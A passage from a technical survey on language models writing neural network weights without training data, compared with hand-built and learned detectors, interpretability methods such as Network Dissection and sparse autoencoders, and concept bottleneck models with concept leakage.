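The seventh task was to tell from a side view whether a uterus bends forward or backward. The prompt defined the bend by the angle between two lines, one along the cervical canal and the other along the uterine cavity. The 293 test and training images are synthetic MRI slices that two radiologists checked. They only became public in February 2026, so they are unlikely to be in the language models' training data.

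The prompt didn't specify which way the body faces in these images. Both models correctly treated the left side as the front of the body. A cavity that leans like a backslash (\\) therefore bends forward, and one that leans like a slash (/) bends backward. All six networks follow this rule.

Opus applied it to the whole image and reached an AUC of 0.764. Astra applied the definition literally. An angle between two lines is a difference in direction, so its networks compare edge directions in the upper part of the image, which Astra treated as the location of the cavity, with those in the lower part, which it treated as the location of the canal. In these images, the canal isn't in the lower part. When Lindholz and colleagues used only the lower three rows of the grid, Opus's networks scored between 0.769 and 0.923, and Astra's between 0.121 and 0.241. The lower rows therefore contain good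 evidence about the bend, but Astra's networks gave it the wrong sign.

The definition was correct, but its grounding, here the assumed position of the canal in the image, was wrong. Because the network has only one convolutional layer, a reader can find this assumption in the signs of the read-out weights, but discovering that it is false requires images. It does not require many, because Astra's networks would have ranked a pair of images, one from each class, wrongly about 86% of the time. Reversing the sign of every score raises the AUC from 0.136 to 0.864, which is better than Opus's result.

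### What the language models already knew

The other six datasets have been public since 2020, and the language models' training data evidently included information about them. In an answer on breast ultrasound, Opus wrote that about 73% of the dataset's images are normal or benign. The true share is 73.1%, which the prompt doesn't mention. Opus also gave the share of pneumonia cases in another test set as about 62%, when it is 62.5%. For the uterus images, by contrast, both models set the output bias to zero, and Astra wrote that it had no basis for assuming that one class was more common.

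These remembered shares did not raise the AUC of the yes-or-no tasks, because changing the output's bias shifts all scores equally and doesn't change their order. Other remembered facts may have raised it. In the same answer on breast ultrasound, the model wrote that malignant masses "in this dataset" tend to be large, dark and central, and it chose the weights on the central cells to match. Lindholz and colleagues concede that they can't separate knowledge of radiology from knowledge of the datasets. Opus's result on the uterus images is the best evidence that a model can write a useful classifier for unfamiliar pictures, but it comes from only one task, which the other model failed.

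Goworek and colleagues tested for a cruder kind of recall, in which the language model reproduces a network it has seen. They asked Astra for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 32 units to classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. The first layer detected strokes, loops and patches of ink, and the second compared them with several hand-drawn variants of each digit. The three networks averaged 49.6% correct, compared with about 10% for guessing. They correctly classified 74% to 86% of the 0s and 1s, but only 17% to 23% of the 9s.

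Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra for networks that classify digits rotated by 90 degrees. These averaged 49.4% accuracy on rotated digits and only about 20% on upright ones, so Astra had written them for the rotated images. Astra is therefore unlikely to have copied stored weights. It may still know what MNIST digits look like, but anyone who writes a digit classifier needs some such knowledge.

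### Digits with feedback

In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) gave a language model more help with MNIST. The network has 5,994 weights and biases. It consists of two convolutional layers, with eight and 16 filters of 5×5, each followed by ReLU and 2×2 max pooling, and then a read-out with ten scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 wrote code that calculated the weights and biases. The rules allowed it to draw filters and templates from formulas, but not to fit, run regressions or search.

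Fable had 50 attempts per run. After each attempt, Toumbourou's program tested the network on 10,000 training images and returned the loss, the accuracy and a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often the network mistook each digit for each of the others. Fable never saw the results on the 10,000 test images. The final score came from the network with the lowest training loss and was 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% in the three runs.

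In the best run, the first network classified 71% of the test images correctly. It had filters for lines at four angles, a second layer that registered strokes and their ends, and a read-out with hand-drawn templates for the ten digits. The confusion matrix for the training images showed where the definitions were weak. The network recognised 96% of the ones but only 47% of the twos, and it mistook 312 of 915 fives for sixes and 266 of 967 sixes for fours.

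Fable then added detectors for loops and corners and reached 83% accuracy by step 18. Next, it measured strokes in the training images, and at step 31 it rebuilt the classifier from those measurements, which raised accuracy to 89%. It calibrated the classifier over the final ten steps and reached 91.3%.

A confusion matrix can be used to measure individual feature detectors. For example, if a network answers "0" when a loop detector fires and "1" when it doesn't, its confusion matrix shows how many images of each digit set off the detector, even though the network is useless as a classifier. Fable used 22 of its 50 attempts for measurements. These counts suited Fable's scoring method, which adds up log-odds. If a loop appears in 90% of zeros and 10% of other digits, detecting one adds ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 to the score for zero. Fable had to guess these frequencies for its first network but could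 measure them later.

Only the first attempt's 71% therefore comes from stated knowledge alone. The remaining 20 points depended on feedback from labelled images, and choosing the network with the lowest training loss also used those labels. The rules prohibited fitting inside the code, but setting log-odds by counting examples is how a simple statistical classifier is trained. Toumbourou compares the result to recognition systems of the 1990s, in which engineers designed features by hand and trained a classifier on them.

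Trained networks are still more accurate. A network of the design that Goworek and colleagues used reaches 96.7% accuracy after training on 60,000 images. A larger, fully connected network in cybertronai's code collection, with 535,818 weights, reaches 98.8%. Even comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0%, well above either network written without data.

| Classifier | Information from MNIST images | Test accuracy |
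|---|---|---|
| Astra's fully connected networks | none | 49.6% |
| Fable's first attempt | none | 71% |
| Comparison with average pictures | labelled images | 82.0% |
| Fable, step 18 | feedback on 10,000 images | 83% |
| Fable, step 31 | feedback and measurements | 89% |
| Fable, step 50 | feedback and measurements | 91.3% |
| Trained, two layers of 32 units | 60,000 labelled images | 96.7% |
| Trained, 535,818 weights | labelled images | 98.8% |

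Several differences could explain the gap between the two entries without data. Fable is a different language model, it could calculate weights with code instead of writing out numbers, and its network was convolutional, so Fable had to define each stroke only once.

### Colour photographs

Digits are dark strokes on a plain background, and people can describe them fairly well as arrangements of lines and loops, but photographs are much harder to describe. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, had Claude Opus 5.5 write networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They tried eight architectures, five of them designed to be easy to write, with named filters for colours and edges. The networks written without labels classified 22% to 27% of the test images correctly. The same architectures reached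 49% to 71% after training on 45,000 labelled images.

Ok and Lee also let Opus look at 192 training images per class, as long as it didn't process them with code. The range stayed almost the same, at 21% to 28%. For digits, measuring the training images had helped Fable considerably. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but counts of how often a filter responds may be more useful for writing a classifier than looking at the images.

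Ok and Lee attribute the failure to the inputs. A language model can describe what a word means, but a filter value at one pixel position has no meaning to describe. Opus wrote a one-dimensional convolutional network that sorts news articles into four topics, given only the topic names and a list of common words, and the network classified 83.9% of articles correctly. A network trained from random weights needed about 9,200 labelled articles to match that. When a pretrained image model supplied the missing grounding by replacing the pixels with a vocabulary of 256 visual patterns, a table of scores that Opus wrote for those patterns classified 96.1% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

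*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) included an easier test with only two classes. Given only the names of two kinds of photographs, Astra wrote a small network to distinguish them. One of three networks passed at a pass mark of 70%, and all four passed at a lower mark.

That task belongs to a benchmark of 1,461 problems in writing, repairing and analysing small networks. Astra solved 83% of them, including all 448 in which the given weights alone determined the answer. Of the 243 problems it failed, 228 depended on real data it couldn't see. On 15 of the hardest problems with unseen photographs, Astra passed one and its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 14. But most of the benchmark's photograph problems start from a trained network, so this improvement doesn't show how well Astra 6.2 would write a photo classifier from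 a definition.

### Whether a language model compiles

A language model doesn't follow a fixed procedure the way a compiler does. When asked three times for the same digit classifier, Astra wrote networks that scored 55.7%, 47.2% and 46.0%. KBANN, by contrast, produces the same network from the same rules every time, apart from the tiny random numbers it adds.

A language model also doesn't guarantee that the weights match the rule, unlike exact compilers such as KBANN and Tracr. Lehmann (2026) notes this difference in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* and therefore measured correctness by testing the written networks on unfamiliar levels of 20 unpublished games. The best language model's networks solved 56% of the test episodes when Lehmann fixed the architecture. Python programs written by the four strongest models solved 97% to 100%, so the models had understood the games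 but lost much of that understanding when they translated it into weights.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani found that Astra mistranslated a single logical operation, OR, into weights. Astra had to change the last layer of a trained classifier for 20 breeds so that each new class covered two similar breeds. In all ten attempts it averaged the two breeds' weights, or did something close to it, and all ten failed. A photograph shows only one of the two breeds, so averaging lowers the combined class's score, and another class can win. Taking the larger of the two weights at each position works for eight of the ten networks. Astra found this solution once the task description mentioned that the layer's inputs are never negative.

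In other respects, the written networks resemble compiled ones. When Lehmann let the language models design their own architectures, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Readers can also check such a translation by reversing it. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network to two language models, which translated it back into Python without running it. Both of the resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations tested.

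The medical networks, the digit networks from a single reply and Fable's first attempt all have weights set by hand from a definition, without fitting. They differ from KBANN's networks because the language model wrote the definition as well as the weights. It also chose the constants that a verbal definition doesn't specify, such as −0.3 for "dark". Fable's final network differs further, because measurements of labelled images determined part of its definition.

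A designer who wants the guarantee of a fixed procedure can have the language model write the rule and its constants, and have a compiler convert them into weights. A compiler with a correct OR would have prevented the averaging error but not the error in the uterus networks, because it would still have encoded the wrong position of the canal in the weights.

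## Hand-built detectors compared with detectors found in trained networks

The trained medical filters looked nothing like the textbook filters that Astra wrote for the same tasks. A trained network could still detect the same parts as a hand-built one, but with less tidy weights. Training doesn't label a network's units (the channels of its convolutional layers), so researchers have to work out what each unit responds to.

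### Matching units to concepts

In 2017 David Bau and colleagues published Network Dissection, a method that labels units automatically. It relies on photographs in which people have marked every pixel that belongs to a concept, such as "water". Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, give the procedure:

1. Run the network on all the photographs and enlarge each unit's feature map to the size of the photograph.
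2. For each unit, find the threshold that its output exceeds at 0.5% of all pixels. These pixels are the unit's mask.
3. Compare the mask M with the pixels C of each concept, over all photographs together.
4. Label the unit with the concept that overlaps the mask best.

The overlap score is the *intersection over union*, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels in both M and C) / (pixels in M or C or both)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if the two areas are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. If a mask has 50 pixels, the area labeled "water" has 200, and they share 40, the union is 50 + 200 − 40 = 210 pixels and the IoU is 40/210 ≈ 0.19.

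The fixed size of the masks limits the IoU score. If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of all pixels and water covers 5%, its IoU for water can be at most 0.5/5 = 0.1, even if the unit responds only to water. A low score can therefore come from a unit that responds only to water but misses some of it, or from a unit that responds mostly to something else.

Mu and Andreas replaced the single labels with logical formulas that join concepts by AND, OR and NOT. They search for a formula that describes an existing unit, whereas a designer compiles a chosen rule into a new one. For one unit, the search found "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". In the example above, suppose that 120 of the 200 water pixels are blue and five of those are in the mask. The formula "water AND NOT blue" then covers 80 pixels and shares 35 with the mask, which raises the IoU to 35/95 ≈ 0.37.

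With 1,105 concepts, there are too many possible formulas to try them all. The search therefore keeps the ten best formulas at each length and extends them by one concept at a time, up to ten concepts. Mu and Andreas applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a common network design, which had been trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten, an increase of 68%. Some increase was inevitable, because a higher limit on length still allows short formulas, but the longer formulas also corrected misleading labels. For example, unit 106 detects sports grounds in general, but its best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, which included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17.

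With an average of 0.099, most of the units' behaviour is still unexplained, partly because the list of concepts has gaps. The formula for one unit was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", three things with vertical rails, but nobody had marked vertical rails in the photographs. The formulas also cannot describe how parts are arranged. They apply to one pixel at a time, so "wheel AND frame" covers only the few pixels, if any, that belong to both parts. A concept definition requires the two parts to be in different places, and Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" and "below" for later work. If a trained network contained a stand recogniser, this search could not find its rule.

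Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 of the units and their formulas by eye. They judged 88 units, or 69%, to have learned a meaningful combination of concepts. Of these, 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, 28 were like the rail detector, and 10 detected a special case of a concept, such as water that isn't blue. The other 40 units responded to at least some unrelated things.

A unit can match its formula closely without being a good detector. In the scene network, units that matched their formulas better tended to be active on images that the network classified correctly, but the correlation was only 0.31. In a second network, which predicted whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The units in that network that were easiest to describe had learned shortcuts, such as responding to the word "sleeping" because it often appears in contradictions.

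### Curve detectors written by hand

The overlap score measures where a unit responds but not how the network computes the response. Researchers can test their understanding of the computation by writing the weights themselves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, did this for the curve detectors of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers designed in 2014. An earlier article from the same project, *Curve Detectors*, explains the choice of curves. They are only a modest step beyond the edges that most researchers agree first layers detect, and artificial curves are easy to generate for tests.

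InceptionV1 has ten units that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. As Rohin Shah summarises the design in the Alignment Newsletter, edge filters combine into rough lines, these into proper lines and slight curves, and these into full curves. At each stage, the positive weights follow the tangent of the larger shape. The same method that built the stand recogniser can illustrate this. An arch has a piece that leans like a slash on the left, a flat piece at the top and a piece that leans like a backslash on the right. Given three feature maps for such pieces, an arch detector needs one positive weight in each:

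```
slash map    flat map     backslash map
0 0 0        0 1 0        0 0 0
1 0 0        0 0 0        0 0 1      bias -2
0 0 0        0 0 0        0 0 0
```

An arch gives 3 − 2 = 1. A straight horizontal line and an upside-down arch each match only the flat piece, so both give 0. The detectors in InceptionV1 use more orientations and graded weights, but they too encode the shape in the positions of the weights.

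Rotating the pattern gives the detector for the next orientation. A curve looks the same only after a full turn, so ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36° apart. Every stage consists of rotated copies of nearly the same unit, so a person who understands one copy understands the others. Shah estimates that this reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50, which would reduce a circuit of some 50,000 parameters to the equivalent of 1,000. Olah (2020), one of the researchers, explains in the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of units across five layers.

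According to Shah, the program's author didn't look at the original weights. The reconstruction is therefore not a copy, although it depends on a long study of the trained network. The team wrote detectors for the lines and curves they knew InceptionV1 uses, rather than working from a concept definition.

Cammarata and colleagues showed artificial curves to both sets of detectors. The hand-written detectors' responses approximated those of the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. The responses match less closely on photographs because the learned detectors handle different colours and textures, while the hand-written ones, as Shah notes, do not.

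The team also put the hand-written units into InceptionV1 in place of the learned ones. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in reverse-engineering networks, Neel Nanda writes that this "(mostly)" recovered the original performance, but gives no figure. The word is hard to interpret, because the ten curve detectors are a tiny fraction of the network's roughly 10,000 units. If the network lost little accuracy without them, even a useless replacement would preserve most of it. A better measure is the share of the loss that the replacement makes good:

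share recovered = (A_hand − A_removed) / (A_learned − A_removed)

Here A is the accuracy with the hand-written detectors, with none, or with the learned ones. Suppose the network scores 70% with the learned detectors, 68% with none and 69% with the hand-written ones. It then keeps nearly 99% of its original accuracy, but the hand-written detectors recover only half of the accuracy lost by removing the learned ones. One of Nanda's open problems is how much of the original performance hand-written curve detectors can recover, especially once they handle colour.

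Removing a unit can also confirm what it does. Olah reports that when the researchers removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, InceptionV1 misclassified right-facing animals.

### Why most learned units are harder to replace

The curve detectors are among the best-understood units in any image classifier. By 2020, Olah's team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of the units in the early layers.

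Many of the other units are *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. A designer who replaces such a unit with a detector for only one of those things loses the rest. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*).

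A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has four units and represents each feature by switching on two of them. Four units form six pairs, so the layer can represent six features. To read out the feature stored in units 1 and 2, the next layer computes the familiar AND:

ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1)

If only this feature is present, its AND gives 1 and the other five give 0. But each unit is active for three of the six features, so someone who looks at a single unit will find that it responds to three unrelated things. Features can also interfere with each other. If the feature in units 1 and 2 appears together with the one in units 3 and 4, all four units are active and all six ANDs give 1. The arrangement is reliable only when few features are present at once, which is often true of the parts in a photograph.

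Texture and colour also make learned detectors harder to label. One unit of InceptionV1 responds to boundaries between objects, but more strongly to those with fur on one side. Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that VGG-16 and ResNet capture edges poorly and rely on colour instead. They also proved that a network cannot represent edges properly in its first convolutional layer. For example, if pixels are either black or white, two pixels have an edge between them exactly when they differ. This is an XOR, so it needs a second layer. A single first-layer filter can detect a change from dark to light or from light to dark, but not both.

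Other learned detectors have no hand-built counterpart because nobody thought of them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of units in InceptionV1 that respond where fine detail borders a smooth, blurry area. Such a change often marks the edge of an object in focus. Researchers could have guessed that the network would detect curves, but they found these units by examining it. A concept definition that lists only named parts would leave these detectors out.

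### Sparse features and extracted rules

If features are spread over many units, the unit is the wrong thing to label. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for the features directly. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the outputs x of a layer as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed pattern over the layer's units, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises large values of fᵢ, so that only a few patterns are active at a time. In the example with four units, an ideal sparse autoencoder would find the six pairs.

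*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to the network's early layers. Some of the patterns it found matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at orientations that no single unit detects. The ten hand-written units in the earlier experiment replaced all the curve detectors that researchers could identify as single units, but the network apparently detects other curves with combinations of units that the replacement did not cover.

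The method also separated mixed units. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder split it into one pattern for each orientation and a third for both. Gorton suspected that the third pattern was an error of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The third pattern became weaker and the other two stronger, which supports that suspicion. The autoencoder also split the unit that prefers fur into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Gorton calls this a very early report and gives selected examples, not a systematic test, so it doesn't establish how many of the network's mixed units would separate as neatly.

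Extracting rules from a trained network is an older idea, as MofN shows, but until recently researchers applied it only to small networks. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models*, present VisionLogic, which extracts rules from full-size ImageNet classifiers. It leaves most of the network alone and works on the units that feed the final read-out:

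1. For each unit, find the class to which it contributes most, and collect the correctly classified images of that class in which it contributes more than any other unit.
2. Use the unit's lowest output on these images as a threshold. Above it, the unit's statement, or *predicate*, is true.
3. For each training image of a class, join the true predicates with AND. Join the results for all the images with OR.

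In one of the paper's small examples, five images give the rule (p₂ AND p₃) OR (p₁ AND p₂) OR (p₁ AND p₃), which is the 2-of-3 rule written out in full. This kind of fragmentation led Towell and Shavlik to look for k-of-n rules.

VisionLogic covers a region of the image with random noise and checks whether a predicate becomes false. It then keeps only that region, fills everything else with noise, and checks whether the predicate is still true. To name the predicate, people compare such regions across many images and identify what they have in common. These checks give stronger evidence than an overlap score because a region that merely tends to appear alongside the real cause would fail them.

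Geng and colleagues found that exact rules can fit the training images too closely, so they rank each class's predicates by how often they occur and use these rankings to classify images, rather than the extracted rules alone. They assign an image to the class in which its predicates have the best average rank, considering only classes whose lists include all of them. For a convolutional network they call ConvNet, this put the correct class first for 67.3% of the test images and among the top five for 81.5%. They also give a "corrected" figure of 80.3%, which is higher than the network's own accuracy, but the comparison isn't fair because the figure excludes the 16% of images whose predicates are not all on the correct class's list.

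Longer explanations are harder to read. For ResNet-50, an explanation contains on average about nine predicates for one image, which a person can check, and 567 for a whole class. For Swin, a transformer, the averages are 54 and 1,227. A hand-written definition of a bicycle has perhaps five conditions, which suggests that it omits much of what the trained network uses.

Research of this kind now concentrates on language models. Sawant and Krejčí prioritize transformers in their review, and Nanda recommends language models over image classifiers for most new work on reverse-engineering. The tools for finding parts in trained classifiers have improved since *Curve Circuits*, but someone still has to work out each circuit to write its replacement by hand.

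### Accuracy, tolerance, labels and cost

| | Hand-built detector | Detector found in a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | close to the learned version for curves on artificial images | higher on photographs |
| Tolerance to variation | only what the designer wrote into the filters | whatever the training images made useful |
| Label | states the intended rule | a guess to test afterwards |
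| Cost | design work for every part | labelled images, then analysis of every unit |

The accuracy advantage of learned features over hand-designed ones is clearest in whole systems, such as the object detectors of Girshick and colleagues. Curves suit hand-built detectors because they are much easier to define geometrically than a wheel in a photograph.

Tolerance explains part of this difference. A designer has to add filters for each kind of change, while a trained network learns to tolerate the changes that occur in its training images without anyone listing them. The network may also depend on colour if it is a reliable clue in those images. Le and Kayal warn that colour can vary unexpectedly elsewhere, which would not affect a hand-built detector that ignores colour.

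Labels are more reliable for hand-built detectors than for learned units, though the difference is smaller than one might expect. The 3×3 bar filter also responds to longer bars, so "bar three pixels tall" describes the designer's intention better than the filter's behaviour. A learned unit's label is uncertain. Olah asks how anyone can know that a unit active on pictures of dog heads isn't detecting snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. To find out, researchers start from a blank or random image and adjust its pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. For this unit, the resulting image contained a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement. Looking only at the photographs that produce a unit's strongest responses can be misleading, so Gorton also sampled photographs from ten levels of response, from weak to strong.

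The effort behind hand-built and trained detectors is hard to compare because the work comes at different stages. Training InceptionV1 on labelled photographs produced all 10,000 of its units at once, including curve detectors that nobody had specified. A research team then spent years naming them. Network Dissection automates the naming but requires people to mark concepts pixel by pixel, and Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five billion samples of the network's activity. The hand-written curve detectors needed hundreds of supporting units for a single family of parts. Once the program is written, though, it produces the weights with almost no further effort, and another designer can change the radius or the number of orientations and run it again.

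### Networks with fixed early layers

Some designers write the early layers by hand and train the rest, as Folsom proposed for the first layer. Writing the first layer by hand has little effect on accuracy, since training usually produces similar filters anyway. It also adds little transparency, because the first layer of a standard ResNet-18 has only 9,408 of the network's roughly 11.7 million parameters, or less than 0.1%.

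The operation that follows fixed filters determines how much they constrain the network. Any 3×3 filter can be written as a weighted sum of nine fixed 3×3 filters, provided none of the nine is a weighted sum of the others. If the next step adds their raw outputs with learned weights, training can therefore rebuild any filter it would have learned without them, and the designer's choice of filters doesn't constrain the network. A ReLU directly after each fixed filter prevents this, because each channel then passes on only the evidence for its own line or edge.

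Le and Kayal propose edge-detection units that go further than a single filter. They built the units to make networks more robust, and report that they reduced the loss of performance and led to different representations in the network. In *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity*, Mendki, Srivastava and Soni (2026) report that hand-engineered models can resemble V1, the first area of the brain's visual cortex, more closely than deep neural networks do. Resembling the brain is a separate goal from classifying images correctly, and they note that recent high-performing networks have become worse models of the visual system.

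The patent *Curvature selective convolution filters for visual processing* extends the fixed part beyond edges. It covers a layer of units for lines at several orientations, followed by layers for curved segments and for nearly straight contours, all configured in advance. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in roughly the same order. Presetting these layers fixes what they detect, but training still determines how the layers above use them, and that use may differ from what the designer intended, as with Gee's corner detectors.

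## Written rules on top of learned part detectors

Another approach trains the part detectors on images and keeps the rule above them readable, the opposite of fixing a network's early layers. The training data provides the grounding that hand-written networks for photographs lacked.

The standard form is the concept bottleneck model, in which a trained network g scores the named concepts and a function f turns those scores into a class:

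class = f(g(image))

Each training image needs a label for every concept and for its class. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2026) trains both stages together by minimising L_class + α · L_concepts, where α sets the weight of concept errors. A designer can instead train g on the concept labels first, so that the class labels never affect the part detectors.

Because f has no other input, a person can correct a concept's score at test time. Suppose f is the rule "two wheels AND a frame AND pedals", and scores above 0.5 count as true. In one photograph the cyclist's feet hide the pedals and the scores are 0.97, 0.94 and 0.20, so the rule is false. Someone who knows the pedals are there sets the third score to 1, and the answer changes to "bicycle". The correction doesn't change the network's weights, so the network can make the same mistake on the next photograph.

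Such corrections often fail. Vemuri and colleagues took bird photographs that several models had misclassified and corrected up to ten randomly chosen concepts in each. No model then classified more than about 14% of these photographs correctly. A person can do better by correcting the concept that misled the model, but must first identify that concept.

### Where the rule comes from

*Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning* (Konstantinov and Utkin, 2024) describes a network that follows rules written by an expert. For example, the rule for a red-headed woodpecker lists five colours and two permitted bill shapes. The network treats the class as one more concept and gives probability only to combinations that obey the rule, so no image can produce an output that breaks it. In one test, handwritten digits are white or blue, and class 1 consists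 of the odd blue digits and the even white ones. Ten digits, two colours and two classes make 40 combinations, of which 20 obey the rule. The network divides a total probability of 1 among these 20, and the probability of "blue" is the sum over the ten that include it.

Listing combinations soon becomes impractical, since 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. Konstantinov and Utkin therefore also turn each clause of a rule into an inequality. For example, "If there are spokes, there is a wheel" becomes P(no spokes) + P(wheel) ≥ 1, which is the same as P(wheel) ≥ P(spokes).

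An experiment on 5,000 digit images compared this network with an ordinary one that predicts digit, colour and class separately. The rule improved the F1 score when few images were labelled, but the advantage almost disappeared once half were labelled. The network's predictions are guaranteed only to obey the rule, so it can still mistake a white 3 for a white 5, because both readings are consistent with the rule.

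Training can find the rule instead. In the model of Vemuri and colleagues, each logic unit receives two concepts, computes smooth versions of all 16 logical functions of two inputs, and learns which of them to use. Exclusive or, for example, becomes a + b − 2ab, which gives 0.74 for inputs of 0.9 and 0.2. The score for each class is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. On CUB, a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species, this model classified 81.1% correctly, compared with 75.2% for a plain concept bottleneck model, which uses a weighted sum of the concepts themselves. On a dataset with more than 500 kinds of scene, both models classified about 85% correctly.

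The gates are readable, but they are not always plausible definitions. One defines a beach house as something that has a railing or is a place for reading. Vemuri and colleagues found that pairing the concepts at random worked as well as learning the pairs. Many different sets of gates therefore fit the data about equally well, and a reader inspects only one of those sets.

*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) avoids the final weighted sum by using only AND and OR units. Each weight runs from −1 to 1. In an AND unit, a weight of 0.8 means an 80% probability that the condition is necessary, and −0.8 means an 80% probability that its absence is necessary. A condition with score c and weight A ≥ 0 contributes the factor 1 − A(1 − c), and the unit multiplies these factors. An irrelevant condition (A = 0) contributes 1, so it has no effect,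 and a certainly necessary one (A = 1) contributes its own score. A separate bias accounts for relevant facts missing from the data.

Perreault and colleagues trained such a network on finished games of tic-tac-toe, labelled only by whether × had won, and it recovered the rules exactly. A similar model that ended in a weighted sum spread the rules over many units. The tests used Boolean data and tables, where each input already has a meaning. To classify photographs, the network would need an earlier stage that detects concepts.

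The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) learns a rulebook, and a neural network picks one rule from it for each image. In each rule, every concept is required, forbidden or irrelevant. For example, if "red" is required, "square" is forbidden and "table" is irrelevant, the rule is "red AND NOT square". CMR evaluates the chosen rule on the concept scores using plain logic.

People can add rules to the book or change a concept's role. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* describes a test with a book too small to hold all the rules for adding two digits. After the researchers added correct rules halfway through training, the learned rules became correct too. A program can also verify properties of the finished book. In a version for celebrity photographs, it confirmed that no rule can label a person both bald and wavy-haired. The proof applies to concept scores, so a bald man whom the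 detector marks as not bald can still be labeled wavy-haired.

The choice of rule is a weak point. The same paper proves that three rules let CMR match any yes-or-no classifier, whatever the concepts are. One rule is always true, one requires every concept to be present, and one requires them all to be absent. At least one of the last two is false for any image, so the network that picks the rule can produce either answer, and the concepts don't explain it. To discourage this, training rewards rules that resemble the concepts in the images they apply to. But on the celebrity photographs, accuracy stayed high as the researchers removed concepts, which suggests that much of the information still reached the answer through the choice of rule.

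A fourth source is a network that somebody has already trained. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, replace everything after the last convolutional layer with rules, in four steps:

1. For each filter, measure how strongly it responds to each training image.
2. Call the filter active if the response exceeds 0.6 times its mean plus 0.7 times its standard deviation.
3. Run a rule-learning algorithm on the resulting table of zeros and ones.
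4. Name each filter in the rules by its overlap with marked objects, much as Network Dissection does.

A typical rule classifies a room as a bathroom if it has a bathtub and no bed, unless a listed exception applies. Training that concentrates each class on a few filters shortened the rules. The rules for telling bathrooms from bedrooms went from 28 conditions to 12 with no loss of accuracy.

For the systems tested on images, the table compares results with those of an ordinary network where the researchers give such a baseline. The NeSyFOLD results are for the version with shorter rules.

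| Source of the rule | Task | With rules | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gates | 200 bird species | 81.1% | not in the main comparison |
| CMR's rule book | three attributes of celebrities | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| CMR's rule book | bird species, AUC × 100 | 60.1 | 64.1 |
| CMR's rule book | sum of two handwritten digits | 97.3% | 83.3% |
| NeSyFOLD | 2 kinds of room | 92% | 97% |
| NeSyFOLD | 5 kinds of room | 67% | 85% |
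| NeSyFOLD | 10 kinds of room | 44% | 70% |
| NeSyFOLD | 43 traffic signs | 85% | 98% |

CMR beat the ordinary network at adding digits, but only CMR had labels for the individual digits. NeSyFOLD's losses grow quickly with the number of rooms. Padalkar and colleagues attribute these losses to the second step, which reduces every graded response to a yes or no. They also suggest writing new rules over existing detectors, such as "beach if sand and water", to recognise a class without retraining. This would combine hand-written definitions with learned detectors, but they leave it for future work.

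### Concept leakage

A readable rule explains a decision only if the scores mean what the concepts' names suggest. *Concept leakage* occurs when a concept's score carries information about the class that the concept does not contain. For example, zebras and tigers are both striped. If a model learns to score "striped" at 0.6 for zebras and 0.9 for tigers, a person reads "striped" in both cases, but f can use the difference to separate the two animals perfectly.

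*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here Ĉ is the predicted score, C is the concept's true value and Y is the class. With equal numbers of zebras and tigers, the true value of "striped" provides 0 bits of information about the class, while the score provides 1 bit, enough to identify the animal.

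Leakage can also make corrections harmful. If a person raises a zebra's stripes score from 0.6 to 1 because it has stripes, the model labels it a tiger. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the same warning and measures leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts.

The bird results of Vemuri and colleagues may show a large gain from leakage. Their logic model reached 81.1% with predicted concepts but only 64% when they trained it on the true ones. Leakage may not account for all of the 17-point difference, because the best possible predictor using the true concepts might exceed 64% and the concept labels may contain mistakes.

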